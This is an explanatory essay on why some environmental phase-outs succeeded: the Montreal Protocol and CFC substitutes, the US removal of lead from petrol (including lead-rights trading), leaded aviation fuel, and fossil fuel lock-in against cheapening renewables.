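The evidence that the treaty itself caused the whole increase is weaker. The comparison molecules can rule out a general boom in chemistry, but not the effect of other news about ozone, which also affected only the CFC substitutes. The hole over Antarctica had become famous, and in March 1988 scientists firmly linked it to CFCs. To test whether pressure from shoppers explained the increase, Dugoua examined six substitutes used only in industrial applications, such as precision cleaning. Patents on almost all of them rose sharply too, which makes that explanation unlikely.

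Expected regulation is a more serious alternative explanation. Her estimates cover everything that followed from the treaty, including its later amendments and the 1990 American law that put it into effect. They compare this with a world in which countries did little on their own. But DuPont had expected strict American rules even without a treaty, and such rules might have prompted some of the same research. The choice of molecules may also inflate the estimates, because most came from a list drawn up 15 months after the signing, when the industry had a better idea of which ones were worth pursuing.

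Dugoua's conclusions became more cautious as the study developed. In the 2021 working paper, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua concluded that the period after Montreal had triggered "almost all" of the science and innovation on substitutes. The 2023 version omits that sentence and states that the treaty led to the development of substitutes. In the abstract of the final version, published under the same title in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Dugoua (2025) makes the more moderate claim that the protocol increased science and innovation on alternatives. The evidence supports that claim well, provided that "the protocol" includes the regulation that came with it.

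### What low expected costs explain

The patents are compatible with Sunstein's view that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected a bargain. A government can expect a change to be cheap before anyone has done the work that makes it cheap, and Dugoua herself describes Montreal as an agreement that governments expected to cost little.

They could be fairly confident because the first cuts did not require new molecules. European aerosol makers could copy the Americans. Users could recycle CFCs or waste less of them, and in 1988 American regulators approved HCFC-22 for fast-food packaging. Costs would rise later, when refrigeration and air conditioning had to change. Dugoua compares this to a cost curve that is low and flat for a large share of the reductions and then steepens, though how much is very uncertain. A treaty requiring a 50% cut could stay mostly on the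 flat part of the curve.

However, low costs may have mattered less to the American government than this suggests. In Sunstein's account, a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle an argument inside the Reagan administration. It found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, under both the Environmental Protection Agency's cost estimate and the industry's. Cheap substitutes probably helped more by reducing opposition from companies and their customers.

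Chance also had some influence. Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents of the treaty within his administration. Britain, the leading European opponent, gave up the presidency of the European Community. That left Germany, Denmark and Belgium, which all favoured controls, to lead the European side of the negotiations. Dugoua takes these events from Benedick's account and notes that none of them depended on how far research into substitutes had progressed.

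### How a 50 per cent cut became a ban

The 50 per cent target was a compromise between an American proposal to cut CFCs by 95 per cent and a European proposal to freeze them. Governments then agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they tightened the controls again and extended them to more chemicals. The United States brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995, after DuPont encouraged it to move faster.

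Dugoua explains the tightening as a sequence in which each cut made the next one cheaper. She is responding to a theory by the economist Scott Barrett, which predicts that large numbers of countries will sign an environmental treaty only if the cuts are so cheap that most would have made them anyway. In that theory the cost of cutting pollution never changes. The 2021 version of her paper lets it fall with experience:

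cₜ = cₜ₋₁(1 − r)^(qₜ₋₁)

Here cₜ is the cost of cutting one more unit of emissions in the current period, qₜ₋₁ is the amount countries cut in the previous period, and r is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose each unit is a tenth of original emissions and r is 0.1. After a 50 per cent cut, or five units, the cost of the next unit falls to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent of its starting level. If avoiding a unit is worth £70 million and cutting it initially costs £100 million, countries would refuse at first but accept once the cost had fallen to £59 million.

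The order of events suggests that this mechanism, though plausible, was only part of what happened. DuPont promised to leave the CFC business in March 1988, before patenting had risen significantly. The expected benefits of tighter limits had also grown by then, since aircraft had detected chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) over Antarctica soon after the treaty was signed, and the Ozone Trends Panel had found ozone losses over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. A government might well have agreed to a ban for that reason even if costs had stayed the same. The dates better fit the view that expectations drove much of the early change, with companies seeing that CFCs had no future, committing to substitutes and then doing most of the inventing. Their commitment also helped persuade governments that a ban was feasible.

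Two other obstacles to a ban were developing countries' demands for access to the new technology and for financial help with the switch. Governments set up a fund to provide the financial help, but they refused to require companies to license their technology, which protected the producers' expected profits.

### What the trade restrictions did

The Montreal Protocol restricted its members' trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals and products containing them. It also threatened to ban imports of products made with these chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. A country that stayed out would have trouble buying CFCs from members and might be unable to sell members refrigerators that contained CFCs. As more countries joined, the market open to non-members would shrink, and staying out would become less attractive.

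This addressed a problem that good substitutes alone could not solve. If only some countries gave up CFCs, factories could move to the others and go on using the cheaper chemical. The American government forecast that, without any controls, the ozone layer would shrink by 50 per cent by 2100. If the United States acted alone, it would delay the damage, but the loss by 2100 would still be 49 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent under the treaty.

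The trade restrictions also gave companies a reason to invest. DuPont wanted broad participation so that competitors could not relocate to countries outside the treaty, and it had little to gain from building expensive factories if half the world could still buy CFCs. Dugoua argues that the restrictions convinced companies the treaty was binding, so a fairly modest target could change their plans. She cites Barrett, who credits the restrictions with solving the enforcement problem, and Ulrich Wagner, who argues that they encouraged nearly every country to join.

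The effect of the trade restrictions is hard to measure because they were introduced in the same treaty as the CFC targets. All the high-income signatories ratified between April and December 1988, and some had good reasons to do so even without the restrictions. The restrictions probably mattered most for countries that expected little benefit from protecting ozone. Developing countries also received easier terms. They could increase their use of CFCs up to a set level for ten years before having to halve it over the next ten.

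### Uses that had no substitute

The treaty treated some uses differently from others, and comparing those uses tests the argument about substitutes better than comparing the treaty with Kyoto. The governments, the damage and the public concern were much the same across these uses, but the available substitutes varied. If substitutes matter, uses without them should have faced looser controls.

Governments generally allowed more time for uses that were hard to replace. The American aerosol ban had already exempted essential uses. In 1987 governments agreed to halve CFCs but only to freeze the main halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Asthma inhalers, halon systems on aircraft and methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, later received exemptions or longer deadlines. Going without these would have had serious consequences, and for inhalers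 and fire extinguishers these could have included deaths. Because of the exemptions, a few difficult uses did not have to delay the ban on all the others, which shows that a treaty can end most of a harm before every user has a replacement.

But it is easy to assume that a use with no substitute yet can never have one. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and DuPont expected them to wait for a drop-in substitute. Instead they switched to water-based cleaning or changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning. The environmental manager of one large company told Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that the company had preferred to move at its own pace. If governments had exempted electronics because it lacked a replacement in 1987, the companies would have had less reason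 to find one.

An exemption does not necessarily stop the search for substitutes, though. The most frequently cited patent in Dugoua's collection is for an aerosol that combines HFC-134a with salbutamol, a common asthma drug.

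## Leaded petrol: the catalytic converter and the removal of lead

Chemical companies developed most substitutes for CFCs after governments had begun to restrict CFCs. By contrast, engineers already knew of alternatives to leaded petrol when American companies started selling it in 1923, but lead stayed in most petrol for another fifty years. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made American petrol stations offer an unleaded grade, chiefly because lead would ruin the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install to reduce other pollutants.

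### Knock and octane

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark ignites it. Higher compression gets more power out of the same fuel, but it can make the fuel explode at the wrong moment. Drivers hear this as a knocking sound. The engine loses power, and severe knock can damage the pistons.

A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock. A fuel that knocks as readily as a mixture of 90 per cent iso-octane and 10 per cent heptane has an octane number of 90. Petrol distilled straight from crude oil scores only about 60 to 75, according to the EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline*, a 1999 manual for governments. Adding up to a gram of lead per litre, in the liquid compound tetraethyl lead, raises the octane number to around 85.

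Engines that burn leaded petrol release the lead as fine particles that people breathe in. Lead impairs children's mental development and raises adults' blood pressure. The harm is diffuse, since no parent can show that a child would have done better at school with less traffic outside.

Refiners can raise octane without lead by blending in other liquids, such as ethanol or benzene. They can also process the oil further to turn its straight-chain molecules into branched or ring-shaped ones, which knock less.

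### The alternatives of the 1920s

Researchers under Charles Kettering at General Motors discovered in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead prevented knock. They already knew of other ways to prevent it. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history of the additive, quotes a 1922 paper in which Kettering's colleague Thomas Midgley wrote that alcohol and benzene had been "known for some time" to reduce knock. Petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent ethanol worked as well as leaded petrol. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which joined General Motors in 1924 to sell the lead additive, had a benzene blend so popular around Washington and Baltimore that the company could not replace it with leaded petrol.

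Lead was cheap, at about a penny for each gallon treated. Midgley calculated in 1923 that General Motors could make 3 cents a gallon on a fifth of the American market, or about $36 million a year.

In October 1924 lead poisoning killed five workers within a week at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol, and the Public Health Service called a conference for May 1925. The companies defended lead partly by claiming that it had no substitute. A month before the conference, Midgley had told chemists that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, told Kettering that there were "thousands of things better than lead". The Commerce Department had reported a week before the conference that some two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol in their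 petrol.

The organisers had planned to hear from people who claimed to have safer additives, but decided at the last minute that this was outside the conference's remit. In January 1926 a panel of medical experts concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban and asked for further research. For the next 40 years, that research came mostly from the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive. From 1930 to 1976, about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

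Kovarik's evidence refutes the claim that lead had no alternative. It is less certain that the alternatives would have been affordable for the whole country. Ford told a member of the panel that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, a gallon of petrol with 10 to 20 per cent alcohol would contain 1 to 4 cents' worth of it, and the alcohol would also replace some petrol, so the extra cost over lead would have been small. But Ford competed with General Motors, and its figure does not show what alcohol would have cost if every refiner had wanted it. Kettering told the conference that the industry could not use the alternatives in "the great volume of fuel" it sold.

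Even a small extra cost was enough to keep refiners using lead. Like the buyers of CFCs, they had no reason to pay more for a substitute that worked no better.

### Why new cars needed unleaded petrol

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to limits on carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburnt hydrocarbons from car exhausts. Carmakers met them with catalytic converters, starting with the 1975 models. A converter passes the exhaust over a metal surface, where the pollutants react to form less harmful gases. Lead deposits on that surface stop the catalyst from working and can eventually block the exhaust.

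A car with a converter therefore needed unleaded petrol for as long as it was on the road. From July 1974 the EPA required all but the smallest petrol stations to sell it. Carmakers had to design fuel inlets that accepted only the nozzles of unleaded pumps. Without these rules, stations would have had little reason to stock a fuel that hardly any cars needed, and carmakers could not have sold cars that depended on it.

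The rules placed little burden on people who already owned a car, because they could go on buying leaded petrol until they replaced the car. Some owners of new cars got round the inlets and used leaded petrol, which damaged their converters. Unleaded petrol cost about 7 cents a gallon more than leaded at the pump in the mid-1980s, although the EPA thought it cost refiners less than 2 cents more to make and attributed the rest to marketing.

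Most of the lead disappeared from petrol as drivers scrapped their old cars. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) cites an internal EPA estimate that limits on refiners accounted for about 36 per cent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead, leaving 64 per cent for the replacement of old cars. With the limits, lead use fell by 1981 to a level that it would have reached in about 1987 through car replacement alone.

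The 64 per cent also resulted from regulation, since new cars needed unleaded petrol only because of the exhaust limits. Those limits would have been much harder to enforce if refiners had been unable to make petrol without lead. The known alternatives were therefore important, but for fifty years they had not been enough on their own.

### Limits on lead itself

The EPA also regulated lead as a poison, separately from the rules that protected converters. In November 1973 it announced a phase-out of lead in all grades of petrol, but it then postponed the first limits on refiners from 1975 to October 1979. In 1978 it set a health-based standard for lead in the air from any source. The standard was 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre averaged over three months, and in 2008 the EPA cut it to a tenth of that, according to the National Academies' *Guidebook for Assessing Airport Lead Impacts* (2016).

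The limits on lead at first applied to the average across all the petrol a refiner made, leaded and unleaded. Large refiners eventually had to keep this average to 0.5 grams a gallon. A company that made equal amounts of both could still put a gram into every leaded gallon, and could comply by selling more unleaded. In 1982 the EPA closed this loophole by limiting leaded petrol itself to 1.1 grams a gallon.

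Between 1976 and 1980, the lead in American petrol fell by 50 per cent and the lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, according to a study by Joseph Annest and colleagues that appears in the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*. Food companies were also using less lead solder in cans during this period, so petrol may not explain the whole fall in blood lead.

### Why refiners came to support the limits

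In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead limits that was widely expected to relax them, but in October 1982 the EPA tightened them. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* attributes this partly to firm public opposition to relaxing the limits, and partly to a change of position among refiners, many of which had opposed regulation since the 1920s. Some had already paid for equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead, and competitors that had not could undercut them if the government dropped the limits.

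Like DuPont with CFCs, these refiners wanted a rule that would bind their competitors, but their main aim was to protect investments that earlier rules had required. An early, fairly weak rule can thus divide an industry and create supporters for a stricter one.

Small refineries remained opposed. They often lacked the equipment to replace lead, and they were losing the favourable treatment they had received under the oil price controls of the 1970s. The EPA responded by letting refineries trade lead rights. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to another.

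Suppose a large and a small refinery each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol a quarter, with 1.3 grams of lead in each gallon. To meet the limit of 1.1 grams, each must remove 20 million grams. This costs the large refinery 1 cent a gram and the small one 5 cents. If they can trade, the large refinery removes all 40 million grams and sells the small one rights to 20 million grams at 2 cents a gram.

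| | Large refinery | Small refinery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without trading | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Cost of removing lead with trading | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Payment for lead rights | receives $400,000 | pays $400,000 | $0 |
| Final cost with trading | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The large refinery now uses 0.9 grams of lead a gallon and the small one still uses 1.3, so the average is 1.1, as the rule requires. Both are better off, and together they save $800,000.

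In 1985 the EPA also let refineries save unused rights to add lead for later, which it called banking. The limit was due to fall from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. A refinery that made 100 million gallons at 0.3 grams per gallon while the limit was 0.5 saved 20 million grams, which it could use to make another 100 million gallons at 0.3 after the limit fell to 0.1. Banking gave refineries more time to install equipment without adding to the total amount of lead. Refiners could use banked rights, or buy them from each other, until the end of 1987.

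Refiners traded and banked lead rights heavily. The share of lead traded as rights rose from about 7 per cent in 1983 to over 50 per cent in 1987. Refiners banked 10.6 billion grams, more than the 7 to 9.1 billion the EPA had predicted. Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that trading saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but the EPA kept no full record of prices, so the estimate relies on anecdotal ones. Loeb considers the savings less important than the political agreement they made possible. The administration could claim to have relieved small businesses of a burden while tightening the overall limit.

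Trading also influenced which refineries bought new equipment. Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell, whose study Newell and Rogers summarise, looked at when refineries installed isomerisation units, which turn straight-chain molecules into branched ones. Stricter limits led to many more installations. Low-cost refineries were more likely to install a unit, relative to high-cost ones, when refineries could trade than when each had to meet the limit alone. They did not test whether trading increased the total number of installations or encouraged new inventions. Isomerisation supplied about 40 per cent of the octane refiners needed in the last stage of the phase-down. Other additives supplied about a third, mainly MTBE, which later caused problems too, and other refinery processes supplied most of the rest.

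Trading unexpectedly allowed anyone who diluted leaded petrol to earn lead rights, because the limit was an average per gallon. A service station that bought 100 gallons containing 110 grams of lead and added 10 gallons of alcohol had 110 gallons, for which the limit allowed 121 grams. It could sell the rights to the remaining 11 grams. By early 1986, about 600 such blenders were reporting trades, compared with some 250 ordinary refineries, and the blenders' reports were full of errors. Other participants sold rights based on petrol they had never made. The EPA began to audit suspect companies, and in 1987 it proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

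### The EPA's costs and benefits

The EPA justified cutting the limit from 1.1 grams to 0.1 grams with an analysis published in February 1985. Its estimates for 1986 compare the two limits.

| Estimated effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40–59 | 5,897 |
| Car maintenance and fuel economy | 1,101 |
| Children's health and schooling | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
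| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Cost of refining** | **608** |

Benefits were almost thirteen times the cost. The estimate for blood pressure was the newest and the most open to challenge, but without it the benefits were about three times the cost. The estimate for children was probably too low, because it included about $3,500 in medical care and remedial teaching for each of 171,000 children with very high blood lead, and nothing for children with lower levels.

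Leaded petrol corroded exhausts and fouled spark plugs, so unleaded made cars cheaper to run, and the savings for drivers alone exceeded the extra cost of refining it. But drivers saw the higher price every time they filled up, while the savings on repairs came later and were hard to connect with the fuel. For this reason, a substitute can lose to a product with a lower purchase price even when the substitute is cheaper overall.

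The EPA also considered banning lead in petrol completely from 1988. It expected this to cost another $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million, but it held back because some older engines seemed to need a little lead to protect their valve seats. Its 1999 manual describes valve-seat damage from unleaded petrol as negligible in ordinary driving. The ban came into force in 1996, when almost no lead remained in American petrol for cars.

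### Aircraft that still use lead

Piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded petrol. The American ban covers only motor vehicles, and these aircraft have no catalytic converters for lead to ruin. There are about 175,000 of them in the United States, according to *Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) by Earthjustice, an environmental campaign group. They use around 180 million gallons a year of a fuel called 100LL, in which "LL" stands for "low lead". Many could run on lower-octane fuel, but those with high-compression engines could not, and an engine failure is much more dangerous in the air than on the road.

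In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved G100UL, an unleaded fuel, for all piston-engine aircraft. Only four airports sold it in 2026, according to *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, on a pilot's personal blog (Papaefstathiou, 2026). Papaefstathiou blames institutions that worried about their next lawsuit or financial quarter, rather than difficult chemistry.

Two other fuels, Swift Fuels' 100R and UL100, are competing with G100UL. In July 2026 the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to its approval of 100R (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*). Swift says 100R can now be used in about 70 per cent of FAA-approved aircraft types, but it does not expect approvals for further high-compression engines until 2027 (AVweb, *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe*). UL100 is still going through the FAA's tests.

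The FAA's transition plan of 30 July 2026 describes the obstacles to using an approved unleaded aviation fuel as a drop-in substitute for leaded 100LL. According to AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*, each developer supports mixing its fuel with 100LL, but none supports mixing it with another unleaded fuel, so a pilot who fills up with one brand may land at an airport that sells only another. Every aircraft also needs at least a new placard and some paperwork, and some may need different ignition timing, fuel-system parts or pistons. The FAA plans to compare the fuels' effects on engines and materials, and expects to finish in spring 2027. It wants the market to choose between the fuels, whereas the pilots' association AOPA wants the agency to help the industry decide.

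Earthjustice argues that approved unleaded fuels exist for nearly all piston aircraft, while the headline of AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework* calls a drop-in replacement "not feasible". Both claims have some support, because a fuel can be legal in an aircraft without being a practical choice for its owner.

In 1974, American rules required petrol stations to stock unleaded fuel. Today, airports that have accepted federal money and that sold leaded 100LL in 2022 must generally keep selling it until a replacement meets legal criteria or the deadline passes. This protects pilots who have no alternative, but it prevents an airport with a single tank from switching early. Offering pilots a choice has not achieved much either. According to AVweb's *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*, Montgomery-Gibbs airport in San Diego sold more than a million gallons of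 leaded fuel over two years and just over 24 gallons of UL94, a lower-octane unleaded fuel that many aircraft cannot use.

The United States aims to stop using leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or the end of 2032 in Alaska. Much of Alaska's fuel arrives by barge in summer, and many of its rural airports have only one tank. The FAA has no detailed schedule for the national switch, and its deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, has said it will not "set an arbitrary date" without knowing that the fuel is safe. AIN's *FAA Releases Plan for Smooth and Safe Transition to Unleaded Avgas* (2026) warns that the 2030 deadline may slip.

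The lack of a drop-in substitute for leaded fuel explains part of the difference between aircraft and cars. But cars were also subject to a rule that made each new model depend on unleaded fuel, and aviation has had no equivalent, so the comparison cannot show whether the substitute or the rule mattered more.

### The end of leaded petrol for cars

Mexico followed much the same route as the United States. It introduced unleaded petrol in 1990, shortly before new emission standards required converters, and changed its taxes in 1992 to narrow the price gap between leaded and unleaded petrol. By the end of 1997 it had stopped distributing leaded petrol. European countries had banned leaded petrol by 2000.

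Most old cars could run on unleaded petrol, so countries with few new cars did not need to wait for converters. Some of these countries had refineries that could distil oil but not raise its octane, so they had to buy new equipment or import high-octane ingredients. The EPA's manual puts the extra cost to refiners at 0.5 to 2 cents a litre, less than drivers would save on maintenance. It describes officials' uncertainty about costs and old engines as a major obstacle, and says that organisations with an interest in selling leaded petrol had encouraged some of the misconceptions. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost a hundred years after the discovery at General Motors.

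## Fossil fuels: how dependence builds up and what cheap renewables have changed

When refiners took the lead out of petrol, drivers kept using the same roads, filling stations and repair shops. Replacing the petrol itself, or the coal in a power station, is much harder because most of the equipment around a fuel works only with that fuel. Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, call the world's energy system the largest network of infrastructure ever built, with assets worth tens of trillions of dollars.

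### How the dependence builds up

The entrenchment of fossil fuels is usually called "carbon lock-in". *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) traces it partly through the history of the car. In 1885 the petrol engine looked less promising than steam or electric power because it was noisy, dirty, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was very cheap, as it was then a hazardous by-product of making kerosene. Luck also helped, as steam cars lost a convenient source of water when horse troughs closed, and a petrol car's victory in an 1895 race led the carmaker Olds to switch to petrol.

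Once a technology gets ahead, its lead tends to grow. Producers spread the cost of factories over more sales and get better at the work, buyers trust a familiar product, and filling stations open where there are customers. Suppose two engines start at the same price and each gets 20 per cent cheaper whenever its total production doubles. If one engine's total production is eight times its rival's, it has doubled three more times, so that engine costs about half as much (0.8³ = 0.51). The rival might have been just as cheap if it had sold as many, but few buyers would pay twice as much for it.

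Companies then organise themselves around the winning technology. General Motors divided its engine development among 22 teams, each expert in one part, such as the ignition or the fuel system, neither of which an electric car needs. Between 1952 and 1995, nearly 90 per cent of American investment capital came from companies' own cash, which they tended to reinvest in the technology that had earned it. Banks preferred borrowers with collateral and a record of repaying debt, so newcomers with a different design often had to find venture capital or government research money on harder terms.

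Once a technology is established, a better engine or a cleaner power station has to compete with everything that has grown up around the old one. Universities set up departments of highway engineering, car workers founded a union in 1936, and drivers joined motoring clubs. American makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks lobbied alongside the clubs for more roads, which made cars more useful. Cars also changed where people lived, worked and spent their free time. In electricity, governments made investment in power stations almost risk-free.

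Unruh supports this with examples but does not test how strong each effect is. His case also depends partly on a disputed claim that people pass up changes that would save them money. In 1980 Britain's Department of Energy found cost-effective ways to cut the energy used per unit of national output by 20 per cent. In 1990, after users had made those savings, another study found a further 20 per cent. Many economists reply that if such savings were real, somebody would already have made them, so the studies must be missing costs such as disruption or managers' time. If they are right, some of what looks like lock-in is the cost of switching. Unruh accepts that research has not settled the matter. He also describes lock-in as persistent rather than permanent, and in a sequel he argued that escaping it may take forces from outside the energy system (Unruh 2002).

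### Emissions from equipment that already exists

Researchers measure one part of this entrenchment by adding up committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment would release if it ran for its normal life. For power stations the sum is

E = Σ K × h × e × (L − a)

where K is a station's capacity, h is the number of hours a year it runs at full output (or the equivalent), e is its emissions per unit of electricity, L is its expected lifetime and a is its age.

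Seto and colleagues cite a 2010 estimate of 496 billion tonnes of emissions for all the world's power stations, vehicles, factories and other equipment, nearly half of it from power stations. The energy sector emitted 35.8 billion tonnes in 2025, according to the *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* from the Energy Institute, a British professional body. The 2010 total equals about 14 years of emissions at that rate.

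"Committed" emissions are less certain than the term suggests, because they depend on how long the equipment runs. A later estimate for power stations alone came to 98 billion tonnes if each runs for 20 years, 307 billion if each runs for 40, and 578 billion if each runs for 60. Owners can close a station before it wears out, and they decide partly by comparing its running and repair costs with the cost of a replacement. These estimates are also more than a decade old, and companies have built many more power stations since.

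Pipelines, refineries and filling stations add little to total carbon dioxide emissions because most of the gas comes from burning the fuel elsewhere. But they are worth very little without the fuel, so their owners have just as much reason to oppose a phase-out.

### What it costs to close a power station early

By the 2010 estimate, every 6 gigawatts of new coal power would emit about 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its lifetime. A 1-gigawatt station would therefore emit about 167 million tonnes over a 40-year life, or about 4.2 million tonnes a year.

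Suppose this station cost $3 billion to build and generates 5 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. Fuel, staff and maintenance cost $30 per MWh and the electricity sells for $50, which leaves $100 million a year. Ignoring interest, this income covers the construction cost after 30 years, and the station makes a profit in its last ten years of operation.

Now suppose the government closes it after 25 years and solar farms supply the electricity at $44 per MWh. That was the world average for new solar farms in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026), a survey by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewable power.

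| Effect over the remaining 15 years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Construction cost the owner never recovers | $500 million lost |
| Profit the owner expected | $1,000 million lost |
| Extra profit for solar companies | $450 million gained |
| **Net cost** | **$1,050 million** |
| Carbon dioxide avoided | 62.5 million tonnes |
| **Net cost per tonne** | **$17** |

Seto and colleagues call the first loss a stranded investment and the second a stranded profit. If the station had closed after 30 years, its owner would have lost only profit.

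A company choosing what to build would prefer the solar farm, because a new coal station costs $45 per MWh even before interest, with $15 for construction and $30 to run. The construction cost of an existing station is sunk, as with the factory boiler described earlier, so the solar farm has to compete with the $30 running cost alone. Cheap renewables can therefore stop new coal stations from being built long before they close old ones. In this example, a tax of about $17 per tonne would close the gap. Seto and colleagues, using older costs, report that replacing coal stations early could take a tax of up to $100 per tonne, and replacing petrol and diesel cars more than $1,000.

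### Free riders or threatened owners

Governments have been reluctant to force such changes partly because countries try to free-ride on each other. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, of which $5 falls on the country with the coal station. If that country acts alone, it pays $17 per tonne to spare itself $5 of damage. If twenty similar countries each cut a tonne, each pays $17 and avoids $100 of damage. All of them gain from an agreement, but each would gain more if only the others made the cuts.

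In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the evidence for this explanation is surprisingly weak, and that conflict within countries between those who would win and lose from climate policy can explain the same events. Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale developed a related idea in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021). They argue that the owners of assets that cause warming, such as coal stations, oppose the owners of assets that warming threatens, such as seaside property. Owners lose political power as their assets lose value, so the balance between the two groups can change even if the treaty does not.

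The two explanations are hard to tell apart because governments often give both reasons at once. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The first condition seems to reflect a worry about free riders, and the second is one a coal company would have wanted. A senator who cared only about protecting coal could sincerely support both.

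The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict a government will do when other countries do nothing. If fear of free riders were the main obstacle, few governments would make costly cuts without a binding agreement. Yet Finland, Norway and Sweden had all introduced carbon taxes by 1991, a year before countries adopted the United Nations climate convention, and California passed its 2006 law on its own. In December 2025 the European Union agreed on a binding target of cutting emissions by 90 per cent from the 1990 level by 2040, a small part of which countries can meet with credits from abroad. The United States was then about to leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which each country sets its own target. Europe's decision came after months of argument among its governments, as the domestic explanation would predict.

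The evidence suggests that domestic conflict explains which governments act, and when, better than free riding does, but free riding may still limit how far they go. The European Union might have cut emissions further if it had expected the United States and China to match it, though nobody can observe what it would have done. Norway fits the domestic explanation poorly, since it taxed carbon while it was a large oil exporter.

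Cheap renewables make the difference between the explanations more important. If solar power with storage cost less than $30 per MWh, closing the coal station would save the country money, so the country would have no reason to wait for other countries. The station's owner would still lose most of its expected income and could still lobby for a subsidy to stay open, a problem that a treaty would not solve.

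### What renewable power now costs

In IRENA's survey, more than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects that began operating in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel station in the same market. The average costs were:

| Technology | Cost in 2025 ($ per MWh) |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 33 |
| Solar panels | 44 |
| Hydropower | 62 |
| Offshore wind | 78 |
| Bioenergy | 86 |
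| Geothermal | 89 |
| Concentrating solar power | 115 |

These are levelised costs, meaning the cost of building and running a plant divided by the electricity it produces over its life, with an allowance for interest. The measure is useful, but it makes wind and solar look better by leaving out when the electricity arrives and what it costs to extend the grid. The 90 per cent figure also covers only projects that developers chose to build, and they prefer windy and sunny sites. The comparison is with new fossil fuel stations, not those already running.

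Batteries are beginning to solve the problem of timing. According to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026), solar farms with enough storage for round-the-clock supply cost $54 to $82 per MWh in very sunny regions. New coal power in China costs $70 to $85, and new gas power more than $100 worldwide. At those prices, replacing the coal station in the example would cost roughly $29 to $62 per tonne of carbon dioxide rather than $17. That is still low compared with many estimates of the damage, but cloudier countries would pay more.

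Renewable power and battery storage have become much cheaper since climate negotiations began. Since 2010 alone, the cost of installing solar power has fallen by 87 per cent, onshore wind by 55 per cent and battery storage by 93 per cent. According to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), by the energy think tank Ember, solar generation rose from 256 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2015 to 2,778 TWh in 2025. In 2025 renewables supplied 33.8 per cent of the world's electricity and coal 33.0 per cent, the first time in a century that coal had come second.

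### Why fossil fuel use is still growing

Most of this new power met extra demand instead of replacing coal and gas. Low-carbon generation grew by 887 TWh in 2025, while electricity demand grew by 849 TWh, so fossil generation fell by only 38 TWh, or 0.2 per cent. Even a fall this small was unusual. Ember counts only five years this century in which fossil generation did not rise, and 2025 was the first in which it fell in both China and India.

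Seto and colleagues write that ambitious climate targets require total emissions to fall by 5 to 10 per cent a year. The world generates about 18,000 TWh of electricity a year from fossil fuels, so a 5 per cent cut would be about 900 TWh. To make that cut while demand kept growing as it did in 2025, clean generation would have to grow about twice as fast as it did in that record year.

Fossil fuels have lost less ground outside electricity. They supplied 86 per cent of the world's energy in 2025, and carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose by 1.1 per cent. According to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), renewables added 3.3 exajoules (EJ) of energy, more than any other single source, while oil, gas and coal together added 6.0 EJ.

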